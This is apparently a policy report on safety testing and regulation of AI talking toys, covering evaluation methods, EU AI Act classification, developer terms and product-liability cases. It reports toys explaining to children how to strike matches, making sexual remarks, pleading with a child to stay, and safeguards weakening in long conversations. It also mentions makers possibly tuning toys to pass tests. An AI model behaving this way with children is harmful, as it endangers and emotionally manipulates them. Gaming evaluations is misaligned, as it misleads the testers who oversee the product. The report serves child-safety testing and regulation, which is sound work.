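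Some of the testing has to go through the toy's microphone. A laboratory could send most of its questions to the server as text, then play recordings of children's voices to the toy to find out how often mishearing changes the answer. The tests should cover every language in which the company sells the toy. Arif and colleagues found that scores were significantly lower in Urdu than in English, although some of the stronger models did as well or better in Urdu.

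Testers should use two separate sets of questions, ordinary ones to measure how often a toy fails and hostile ones to show how it fails. For the ordinary set, Arif and colleagues rewrote questions and situations that parents, teachers and childcare workers had described online, and a child psychologist reviewed them. Cohere Labs' *Talking to a 4-Year-Old* has 2,312 prompts in 23 languages and comes with a companion app for ages four to eight, which is closer to the age of many toy owners. For the hostile set, *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) proposes an evaluation framework based on expert guidance and real incidents.

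The hostile questions should also include the tricks children play. In *If My Toy Could Talk*, 19 of 68 children told their toy something false to see whether it would agree. Dangol and colleagues found that AI toys consistently failed to recognise teasing. Anyone can read most of the published question sets, so a laboratory should keep some of its questions secret and replace them regularly. Otherwise companies could tune a toy to pass the test, as FoloToy may have done with the subjects PIRG tested.

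Long conversations need separate tests, and simulated children make those tests practical. Arif and colleagues had a language model play a child with a goal, such as asking innocent follow-up questions about a phrase overheard at school. The quality of the answers fell by up to 0.96 points over the conversation. KORA, a child-safety testing project, uses the same technique to score 11 finished AI apps on 26 risks, but its simulated users are aged 10 to 17, older than the children most talking bears are made for. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) simulates users at several stages of childhood.

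KORA's *We evaluated the AI apps kids use* acknowledges that its AI-simulated child may not talk like a real one and that short conversations cannot capture a bond that builds over weeks. A laboratory could reduce the first problem by comparing simulated conversations with real ones that parents had agreed to share. Addressing the second would require studying families over months, which is too slow for a test before sale.

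A refusal should not automatically count as a pass. In the tests by Arif and colleagues, 83.8% of the answers about self-harm refused to help without offering adequate guidance. Of 65 answers to questions in which a parent or relative might be the one causing harm, about a quarter advised the child to turn to a parent or family member without ruling out the person responsible. Toy makers and testers tend to treat "ask a grown-up" as a safe reply, but for these children it could be the wrong one. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) also covers responses that deepen a child's emotional dependence, which a filter for rude words would not catch.

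Judging 30,000 conversations at two minutes each would take people 1,000 hours, so an AI judge will have to do most of the work. Cohere Labs compared its AI judge with five others and found agreement of up to 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But AI judges can agree and still be wrong, and Common Sense Media's *Making AI Safety Evaluations Smarter* warns that a judge may have the same blind spots as the system it assesses. The organisation's own staff and child-safety experts hold and review the conversations, which gives better judgements but far fewer of them. A sensible compromise is for people to check every conversation the AI judge flags and a random sample of those it passes. If that sample showed that the judge missed a fifth of failures, the laboratory would need 37,500 clean conversations instead of 30,000.

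Other parts of the test can be much simpler. KORA adds 22 checks of a product's visible design, such as its account settings. For a toy, similar tests could check whether it listens without a button press, whether it stops when a child says goodbye and whether the parental time limit works. The results should be the same for every toy with the same software, so a few samples would be enough.

Setting the pass mark is the hardest part. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety and the Results* that the average model failed nearly half of KORA's scenarios, but these were chosen to be difficult, so the figure doesn't show what a toy should achieve. A standard would probably need different limits for different failures. It might allow an occasional answer that is too complicated for a five-year-old, but require strong statistical evidence that sexual content and instructions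 for using dangerous objects are very rare.

A standards committee could also reduce the amount of testing by restricting how toys are designed. It could require toys for the youngest children to choose from approved replies, as Hello Barbie did, or to clear their memory after a set number of exchanges, since guardrails weaken as a conversation grows. Children might find such toys duller, but a laboratory could read every approved reply, and could test the memory limit on a dozen stuffed toys, as it now tests their seams.

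## When the EU AI Act treats an AI feature in a product as high-risk

The European Union's new toy regulation leaves AI-specific hazards to the AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024. The AI Act bans a few practices, requires disclosure for some kinds of AI and leaves most of the rest alone. Its strictest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk AI systems. A company that sells one must assess and reduce its risks, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and make the system suitably accurate and robust. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18.

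No European law now specifies duties like these for what a talking bear says. Whether the AI Act will impose them on the bear's maker depends on Article 6, which the EU amended in July 2026.

### The two conditions of Article 6(1)

An AI system in a product is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product regulated by one of the laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or be such a product itself. Second, the listed law must require a third-party conformity assessment of the product, usually by a notified body. A feature that meets only one condition is not high-risk under this article, even if it could cause serious harm.

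The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how the Commission reads both conditions. Annex I is an exhaustive list of laws, including those on toys, radio equipment, gas appliances and medical devices. Products for home use are not exempt. An AI system can qualify even if the company supplies it as a software update, an add-on or a remote service, so a toy maker cannot avoid the Act by running the model on a remote server.

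The Act also has a separate list of high-risk uses in Annex III. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives examples such as scoring exams and sorting job applications. Toys and kitchen products rarely do anything on the list, but it includes emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. A toy that used its camera to detect whether a child was sad would probably be high-risk. A toy that guessed the child's mood from a transcript would probably not be, because a transcript is not biometric data.

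### The amended definition of a safety component

The original AI Act defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of people or property. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept both parts of that definition and added that a component has a safety function if the company supplying it intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. In the preamble, legislators explained that the old wording could have made too many systems high-risk.

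The amendment also added three paragraphs to Article 6. Under Article 6(1a), an AI system is not a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. But under Article 6(1b), a system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety is still a safety component. Under Article 6(1c), an outside assessment does not meet the second condition if the law requires it solely because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as radio interference.

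Since Article 6(1b) overrides Article 6(1a), a company cannot rule out that a feature is a safety component by calling it "user assistance". The company decides what the feature is for, but the consequences of a failure depend on the product. The European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the AI is still a safety component if its failure could release carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. AI that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would lead only to discomfort or higher bills.

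The Commission published this draft on 19 May 2026, before the amendment passed, so the draft quotes the old definition, but its account of a safety function closely matches the new wording. The guidelines had been due on 2 February, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, and companies could comment on the draft until 23 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

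### The recipe assistant and the smart oven

A supermarket's recipe assistant fails the first condition, because neither food law nor the General Product Safety Regulation is in Annex I. Annex III does not list food advice either, so the assistant is not high-risk even if it wrongly tells the parent of an allergic child that a granola bar is nut-free.

The assistant could become high-risk if the supermarket gave it a medical purpose. EU law treats software intended to help manage a disease as a medical device, and most such software needs an assessment by a notified body. The same meal planner could therefore be high-risk if advertised to dialysis patients, but would not be if advertised for quick dinners. A disclaimer may not help, because the European Commission says that ruling out a high-risk use in the terms of service is insufficient if the company's examples or marketing promote that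 use.

Most smart appliances also fall outside the high-risk category. In the Commission's draft, the AI in most smart thermostats, washing machines, refrigerators and televisions is not a safety component, because a failure would probably cause only inconvenience, discomfort, poorer performance or "incorrect suggestions". The draft mentions smart door locks and child locks as possible exceptions.

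An oven whose AI can switch on the heat is another likely exception, because a malfunction could start a fire. The AI would then meet the first condition if the oven falls under a law in Annex I. In a gas oven, the AI would also meet the second condition and be high-risk, because EU law requires a notified body to examine each type of gas cooker. An electric oven with Wi-Fi falls under the Radio Equipment Directive, which lets the manufacturer assess electrical safety without a notified body. Under Article 6(1c), an outside assessment of the oven's radio signals would not count. The electric oven's AI would not be high-risk, even though it could start an equally serious fire.

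This odd result arises because the AI Act relies on existing product laws to determine which goods need outside scrutiny, and legislators wrote those rules with gas leaks and radio signals in mind.

An oven that only gives advice is harder to classify. If it recommends too short a roasting time for chicken, the family may fall ill. The Commission treats incorrect suggestions as a minor nuisance, but it was discussing products such as washing machines, where a bad suggestion can do little harm.

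### Is the bear's conversation a safety component?

The AI in a talking bear raises the same problem about advice, with a much younger user. Toys are in Annex I, so the first condition depends on whether the AI is a safety component. (A lawyer could argue that the whole bear is an AI system and therefore is itself the regulated product. But the Commission's draft discusses AI in a connected toy as a possible component, and so does the preamble to the toy regulation.)

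A toy maker could argue that the AI in a talking bear is not a safety component because it is there to entertain a child and answer questions, not to prevent injuries. The Commission gives a music recommender in a connected toy as an example of a feature that is not a safety component. Its draft also requires more than a theoretical possibility of danger and considers how far the AI influences the product's hazards. The maker could point out that matches and kitchen knives are not part of the bear, and that there is no record of an AI toy injuring a child. It could also argue that a bear that accurately explains how to strike a match has not malfunctioned.

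Most of these arguments have good answers. The music recommender example fits a toy that plays stories better than one that makes up its own replies, because a recommender can at worst choose an unsuitable song, while a foundation model can talk about anything. The draft counts incorrect outputs and performance drift as failures. A bear sold for conversation with three-year-olds also fails at its purpose when it explains to a child how to use matches, even if the explanation is accurate. The matches are not part of the bear, but the draft defines endangerment as an increase in hazard, and matches are more dangerous to a child who has just learned how to use them.

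The test in Article 6(1b) is also whether a failure "would endanger" health and safety, so it depends on the consequences of a failure, not its frequency. The AI in a toy bear could still be a safety component even if the maker showed that it gave a dangerous reply only once in 100,000 conversations. The lack of recorded injuries therefore matters less here than it would in a decision to recall the toy.

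Sexual talk is a weaker basis for classifying a toy as high-risk. The Commission includes mental harm, but its example is psychological trauma that significantly affects a person's ability to do ordinary tasks. One explicit remark to a child who does not understand it is unlikely to have that effect, although months of such talk might. A toy bear that pleads with a child to stay is even further from the Commission's example.

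The same AI system produces all the bear's replies, so if one kind of reply is dangerous enough, the whole system is a safety component. AI that talks freely with young children is probably a safety component, but AI that only chooses among replies the maker has approved probably is not.

Some guardrails are themselves AI systems, such as a second model that checks each reply before the bear speaks. If the maker intends that model to protect children from harm, it has a safety function and meets the first half of the definition. A maker that installed and advertised such a filter would then have a safety component in its toy, while a competitor that installed no filter could claim to have none. Authorities have good reason to prefer the broader reading, which applies Article 6(1b) to the conversation itself, because the toy without a filter would then also contain a safety component and this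 perverse result would be avoided.

### Does every toy need an outside assessment?

If the second condition applied only to toys that had to go to a notified body, a maker that certified its own toys under harmonised standards could avoid high-risk status.

The European Commission rejects that reading. In its view, the test is whether the product law subjects the toy to enhanced scrutiny before sale, and self-certification that depends on harmonised standards counts as such scrutiny. It cites recital 15 of the Toy Safety Regulation, under which the maker's choice of procedure "should not affect the classification" of a toy's AI. On this reading, every toy meets the second condition, so the classification of an AI toy depends only on whether the AI is a safety component. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026)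 describes the Commission's interpretation as broad and says it covers more AI systems than businesses may have assumed.

The European Union has since amended another binding article, Article 43(3), in a way that supports the Commission. Under the amendment, manufacturers need not choose an outside assessment only because their product contains high-risk AI. That rule would have little purpose if AI became high-risk only when an outside assessment was unavoidable. The amendment therefore helps answer two objections an industry lawyer could raise, that an assessment the maker may lawfully skip is not a required one and that a recital cannot change the meaning of a binding article.

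To certify a high-risk toy themselves, makers must also follow harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management at companies that provide AI systems, and were still developing the rest. Until they finish, or the Commission issues common specifications, makers of high-risk toys will need a notified body.

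Notified bodies that already assess toys may also assess high-risk AI in them if an authority has checked that they are competent to do so, and they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The new list of designation codes has separate entries for AI in toys and for generative AI, so a laboratory experienced in physical toy testing will also have to show that it understands language models.

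### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties for AI in products were due to apply from August 2027, but the amendment postponed them by a year because the standards and the national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's first bans apply, including the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age |
| 2 August 2026 | Companies must disclose that a user is talking to an AI |
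| 2 December 2026 | New bans apply to AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product law can replace AI Act duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to the uses in Annex III, such as emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in products, including toys |
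| 1 August 2030 | The new Toy Safety Regulation applies |

For two years, makers of high-risk toys will have to meet the AI Act's duties alongside the 2009 toy directive. The two should work together, because the directive also lets makers self-certify only if they apply harmonised standards. But the directive predates the AI Act and contains nothing like recital 15, so makers will have more room to argue that their toys are not high-risk.

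Many AI toys will remain exempt from the high-risk duties after the start date because they are already on sale. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before that date, it can keep selling the model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the AI system's design. A toy bear launched in July 2028 could therefore remain exempt into the 2030s.

The amendment does not specify whether putting a new foundation model in the same bear is a significant change. It should be, because the new model could alter every reply, and the bear's AI is high-risk because of its replies. But that rule would give companies a reason to keep an old model when a safer one was available, since switching would end the exemption.

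### Where product law can replace the AI Act

Manufacturers complained that they had to meet overlapping requirements in the AI Act and in the law on their own products, and the European Union responded in two ways.

Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that limit particular AI Act duties where a product law offers equivalent or better protection. The Commission adopts delegated acts under powers that legislators have given it, and the European Parliament or the Council can block them. The limits may cover duties such as risk management, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, but must not reduce the overall level of protection.

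Some of these duties resemble existing toy rules. A toy maker already has to assess hazards and keep technical documents, and repeating that analysis would add no protection. Toy law has no obvious equivalent to the duties on accuracy and robustness, because legislators deliberately left AI-specific requirements to the AI Act. If a delegated act accepted toy law's general safety requirement as a substitute for those duties, neither law would set specific requirements for what a toy says. The condition of equivalent protection should prevent this if the Commission applies it strictly.

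Legislators went further with machinery and took it almost entirely out of the AI Act. The Commission must add AI requirements matching those in the Act to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. This affects consumer products such as robot lawnmowers, but not household ovens, which machinery law excludes. The approach is sensible if the Commission writes strong requirements on time. Doing the same for toys would leave a gap, because no one has been instructed to write AI requirements into toy law.

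The amendment also gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems built by the same company or group that developed the underlying model, except for products covered by Annex I. The Office would therefore supervise a model developer's own recipe chatbot. National authorities would usually supervise a supermarket assistant built on another company's model, as well as any talking toy, even one made by the model developer.

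### Rules that apply whatever the risk class

Two parts of the AI Act already apply to AI toys, whether or not their AI is high-risk. One is Article 5, which forbids AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the AI has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

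The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the banned practices give the example of a toy that offers children rewards for completing increasingly risky challenges. Most of the failures that testers have recorded fit the ban much less well. Kumma, the bear that explained how to strike a match, answered a question and did not press anyone to act on the answer. The robot Miko 3 comes closer, because it said it would be sad if the user left and offered daily rewards, and young children are especially likely to believe that a toy has feelings. An authority would not have to show that the company intended any manipulation, but it would have to show that significant harm was reasonably likely, and there is still little evidence about how such pleas affect children.

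The bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 show how the EU could write a rule about what an AI system produces. They apply to AI intended to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. They also apply if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The preamble lists suitable safeguards, including refusal training, prompt guardrails and filters. The bans would cover a toy that generated such images on a screen, but they are unlikely to cover sexual talk. Legislators could use much the same test for a toy that gives young children instructions for using dangerous objects.

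Article 50 requires companies to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. On 20 July 2026, the Commission adopted final guidelines on this and the Act's other transparency duties, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that the duties began to apply on 2 August.

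A supermarket assistant can easily meet the duty with a label, and few adults would mistake an oven for a person. A talking bear is different because the parent who bought it knows it is a machine but the child may not, as BSI's survey of parents suggests. Under the Act's preamble, companies should take account of users who are vulnerable because of their age, so a line on the box is probably not enough. The bear could say at the start of a conversation that it is a computer and not a person, but a three-year-old may not understand and may well become attached to it anyway.

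The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would address that attachment. It would require providers of AI companions accessible to minors, and of some general chatbots, to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency. Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the AI Act was not written with people's relationships with conversational AI in mind. Roeingh also asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time, which is an unsolved problem for anyone testing a toy before sale too.

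## Who answers for the output: model developer, product maker or retailer

Most of the duties described so far fall on the company that sells a toy under its own name, although that company usually rents the model and cannot control how it changes. The law could also hold the model's developer or the shop that sold the toy responsible for what it says, but it currently treats the three very unequally.

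### What each company knows and can change

| Company | What it knows | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained and tested the model, which weaknesses remain, when a new version is due | The model's behavior in every product that uses it, and each customer's access |
| Toy maker | The child's likely age, the prompt, the filters and, if it keeps transcripts, the conversations | The prompt, filters, memory, choice of model and advertising |
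| Retailer | The supplier's documents, customer complaints and returns | Whether the toy stays on sale and how the listing describes it |

The developer could learn more about the toy than most parts suppliers can about the products their parts go into. Each request includes the toy maker's prompt, and a prompt like FoloToy's template, which specifies language a five-year-old can follow, strongly suggests that the user is a child. A developer that searched its traffic for such prompts would probably find many of its toy-making customers.

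If a talking teddy bear makes a sexual remark to a child, the toy maker can add a filter within days. The model developer could train the model to avoid the subject, but nurses and novelists use the same model and have good reasons to discuss it. The toy maker is therefore mainly responsible for keeping the toy off unsuitable subjects. If the model stops following the toy maker's instructions after forty exchanges, responsibility falls mainly on the developer, because only the developer can repair that fault.

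### What EU law asks of model developers

The EU's AI Act places some duties on model developers regardless of the product that uses the model. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The developer must also give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties. Article 54 requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

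An annex lists the minimum that this information must include, such as the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy and the maximum size of its inputs. The list doesn't cover how the model behaves with children or how far its guardrails weaken in long conversations. A toy maker could request these facts, arguing that it needs them to understand the model's limits. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have promised to answer such requests within 14 days under normal circumstances. A toy maker can also complain to the Commission's AI Office, and the Commission has been able to fine model developers since August 2026.

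Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training GPT-4o, Kumma's default model, probably took more than that. These developers must test their models with hostile prompts, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

A sexual remark by an AI teddy bear almost certainly isn't a systemic risk under the EU AI Act. The Act's definition covers risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market. One model could run a hundred brands of toy, so the reach might be large enough, but a much weaker model could make the same remark, probably more often. The code of practice names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss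 of control over AI, and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Article 53 therefore matters more to a toy maker than Article 55, which deals with systemic risk. But Article 53 only requires the developer to give the maker information, not to fix anything.

### American laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. All of them must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The risks from a talking toy bear fall far short of the law's definition of catastrophic, which covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack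 with a biological weapon.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a new frontier model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use when they release it, which could help toy makers and parents. If those restrictions rule out children's products, a retailer that knew which model a toy used could check the toy against them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also addresses disasters and would not cover the bear.

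Congress is considering three broader proposals, described in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. All three would create a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act concern the evaluation and release of dangerous models, so they are unlikely to affect what a toy says. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It might cover the bear, depending on whether a remark counts as an action and whether a child is a third party or simply the user.

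The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs. That would help the family of a child injured by an AI toy, but it would not require anyone to test the toy before selling it.

### When the toy maker becomes the provider

The AI Act places the duties for high-risk AI systems on each system's "provider". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, includes the Article 25 rules for deciding which company that is. The AI in a talking bear is probably high-risk if the bear converses freely with young children. If it is high-risk, the toy maker is the provider as long as the AI carries the maker's name, even if the maker adds the AI through a software update after selling the bear.

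A company can also become a provider by changing a system's purpose, for example by turning a general-purpose chatbot that is not high-risk into a high-risk toy. The chatbot's original provider loses that status for the new system but must help the new provider.

In July 2026 the European Union specified what this help includes. The original provider must supply enough documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. The information about failure modes may be the most useful to a toy maker, because a developer such as OpenAI could measure how quickly its safeguards weaken in a long conversation far more easily than a small company could.

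The original provider can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". One sentence in the terms of use might be enough. A toy maker that ignored it would still become the provider, with all the duties that entails and no right to the original provider's help.

This exclusion appears only in Article 25(2), which covers finished AI systems. Most toy makers instead build their own system around a model they send requests to. If that system is high-risk, Article 25(4) requires the model supplier and the toy maker to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the toy maker needs to comply fully. Article 25(4) has no opt-out, and its exemption for suppliers of free and open-source tools doesn't cover suppliers of general-purpose models.

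A developer could still refuse to serve toy makers, since Article 25 does not oblige it to sell to them. On the article's plain wording, though, a developer that knowingly supplies a toy maker cannot avoid the agreement by forbidding high-risk use in its terms. Its lawyers would probably argue that a company that forbids high-risk use has not supplied a model for that use. That argument is reasonable when a toy maker hides its business, but weak when the developer has announced a toy company as a partner.

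Standard terms accepted with a click might count as a written agreement, but only if they promise the help the toy maker needs. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, which would help small toy makers with little bargaining power. None of this will apply to toys until August 2028, when the high-risk duties for AI in products begin. If a toy's AI is not high-risk, its maker has only the general information that Article 53 guarantees.

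### What importers and shops must check

Importers of high-risk AI must verify before sale that the provider has completed the conformity assessment and prepared the technical documentation. Retailers, which the Act calls distributors, have a lighter duty. They must check that the product has its CE marking (the maker's sign that it meets EU requirements), declaration of conformity and instructions, which they can do without switching the toy on.

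A retailer that has reason to believe a product breaks the rules must stop selling it. It must also correct, withdraw or recall units it has already sold, or ensure that another responsible company does so. A published test showing that a bear explains matches to children would be hard for a retailer to ignore. A retailer that sells the bear under its own brand becomes the provider itself, even if it had no part in designing the bear.

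EU toy law divides responsibility in much the same way, whether or not a toy's AI is high-risk. In the United States, a retailer that imports toy bears directly from a factory in China is responsible for the bears' certificates.

### The developers' own rules

Until 2028, a developer's terms of use are often the only rules connecting it to a particular toy. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that three of the four toys in PIRG's 2025 survey relied on some version of ChatGPT, although OpenAI has said that children under 13 may not use its models. The committee asks how toys for three-year-olds can be compatible with that rule.

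The usual answer is that OpenAI's customer is the toy maker, not the child. In late 2025, OpenAI's usage policies did not ban children's products outright, but they forbade customers to expose minors to age-inappropriate sexual or violent content. Under those terms, a company could build a talking bear like Kumma, but the bear's explicit conversations were a breach.

Other developers have different rules on use by minors. Google's 2025 terms for its Gemini interface prohibited use in any service directed at people under 18 or likely to attract them, which would rule out a talking bear. FoloToy nevertheless lists Gemini among its suppliers. Since 2024, Anthropic has allowed organisations to build products for minors if they add safeguards such as age checks, content filters and monitoring, and it reserves the right to audit them.

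Google's ban is the clearest, but a ban works only if the developer looks for breaches. PIRG found that major developers asked a new customer for little more than an email address and a credit card. OpenAI cut off FoloToy only after PIRG had published its findings. Developers run automated checks for abuse, but a filter for dangerous requests may miss a toy that sends thousands of harmless ones. Asking every new customer whether children will use the product would take little effort, and a false answer would at least be evidence against the customer later.

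Terms of use also usually make the customer responsible for its own application and cap the developer's liability, and an injured child's family has no contract with the developer to enforce. They have little practical force over models with downloadable weights, because a toy maker can run such a model on its own servers, where the developer can't cut off access.

### Liability in Europe

Liability law lets an injured person claim compensation whether or not a regulator has acted. In the EU, Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires the injured person to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the company was careless. Toys placed on the market by that date remain under a 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

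The new directive includes software in its definition of a product, even if it runs on a remote server, and counts "medically recognised" harm to psychological health as damage. A child who develops an anxiety disorder could therefore have a claim if a doctor diagnoses it and the family can connect it to the toy, but being upset would not be enough. Harm from a toy's sexual talk would be hard to prove, because the evidence would have to separate the toy's influence from everything else in the child's life.

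The directive's preamble complicates claims about speech because it excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. The EU Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had recommended a horseradish treatment for pain and told readers to leave it on for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

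This ruling fits a talking bear poorly, though the bear's maker would rely on it. A newspaper is the same object whatever its health column recommends, but buyers pay for the bear's software to compose each reply. Courts must also consider the needs of a product's intended users and the effect of its ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. A free-talking bear that teaches a three-year-old to light matches is probably defective as software, though no court has yet decided the point.

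British law has changed less. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 also imposes liability without proof of carelessness, and its definition of personal injury includes mental impairment. But the Act defines a product as goods or electricity, so a toy bear qualifies while a model running on a remote server probably doesn't. A family could sue the bear's producer or importer more easily than the model's developer. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, began reviewing these rules in 2025.

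### Garcia v. Character Technologies

American product liability is mostly state law. In most states, a seller of a defective product is liable even without proof of carelessness. This rule, called strict liability, applies only to products, and courts have traditionally treated software as a service. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will extend strict liability to language models.

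The most influential ruling so far is the May 2025 decision by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had spent months talking to characters on the Character.AI app before he died by suicide in 2024. She sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. The judge had to decide only whether the case could continue, and for that purpose assumed that Garcia's allegations were true.

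The defendants argued that the app was a service. The judge noted that courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, but may treat the medium that carries them as a product. A Florida court had applied this distinction to the ride-hailing company Lyft's app, which had allegedly distracted a driver. The judge therefore treated Character.AI as a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app, and not from the ideas expressed in it. Garcia had complained that the app did not check users' ages, did not let them exclude indecent content and gave its characters human mannerisms. The judge treated these as design choices that had made the harmful conversations possible.

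This distinction helps families, but it is unstable because a lawyer can redescribe almost any harmful sentence as a missing filter. A family suing over a toy bear's sexual remark would complain that the maker had not screened the replies, and the maker would answer that screening matters only because of what the words mean. If courts always accept the family's description, the exclusion for ideas will protect almost nothing a chatbot produces, but if they never accept it, toy makers will have little legal reason to install filters.

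The defendants also invoked the First Amendment. The judge let them rely on their users' right to receive speech but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company that leaves decisions to an AI model has made an expressive choice of its own. By that reasoning, a doll with scripted lines could have stronger First Amendment protection than an AI bear, because human writers chose everything the doll says.

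Google's part in the case matters most to model developers. Under the Florida law that the judge applied, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it took a substantial part in integrating the component and the integration caused the defect. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed AI technology to the app and supplied computing services tailored to Character Technologies' needs, and the judge let the claim continue on that basis. Publishing similar technology would not have been enough. Google responded that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

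### After Garcia

The judge refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal the ruling immediately, National Law Review reports, and the parties later settled, so it was never fully tested. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, an article by lawyers at Arnold & Porter, concludes that as of February 2026 courts had adopted no general theory of duty or defect for generative AI. Law professor Eric Goldman had warned, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that early wins like Garcia's could give false hope about how such cases will end.

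More cases have followed, mostly against OpenAI. In February 2026 a California judge grouped twelve of them for joint handling in San Francisco Superior Court under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The title is not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product. In a separate federal case over a killing by a ChatGPT user, a judge let the claims proceed in April, but Courthouse News reports that the judge was deciding whether to wait for a similar case in state court.

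Google argued in a May 2026 motion that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Some plaintiffs have avoided the product question. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* describes a suit in which the insurer Nippon Life treats ChatGPT as a service and accuses it of practising law without a licence.

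The most useful precedent for families may be a March 2026 verdict in which a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users. Epstein Becker Green regards the verdict as an application of product liability logic, but SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* points out that the court declined to extend product liability to the platforms and that the plaintiffs won on negligence. They had to prove that the companies were careless, which is harder than proving a defect, but they did not have to show that a platform is a product. A family could also sue a model developer for negligence.

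State attorneys general can sue under consumer-protection law without relying on either theory. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that eight of them filed coordinated cases against OpenAI in October 2026, and that many of the claims echo an earlier set against Meta. The OpenAI cases concern ChatGPT, which the company sells under its own name. None of the rulings described here decides what a developer owes a child who talks to its model through another company's toy.

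### An update, a match and a burned hand

Suppose a small company sells a talking bear for children aged three and up. The company rents the bear's model through the developer's interface, under terms that let the developer update the model. Before launch, the company runs thousands of test conversations and finds no dangerous replies. Six months later, the developer releases an update that makes the model more likely to answer practical questions. A five-year-old asks the bear about birthday candles, and the bear explains how to strike a match. The child later finds some matches and is burned.

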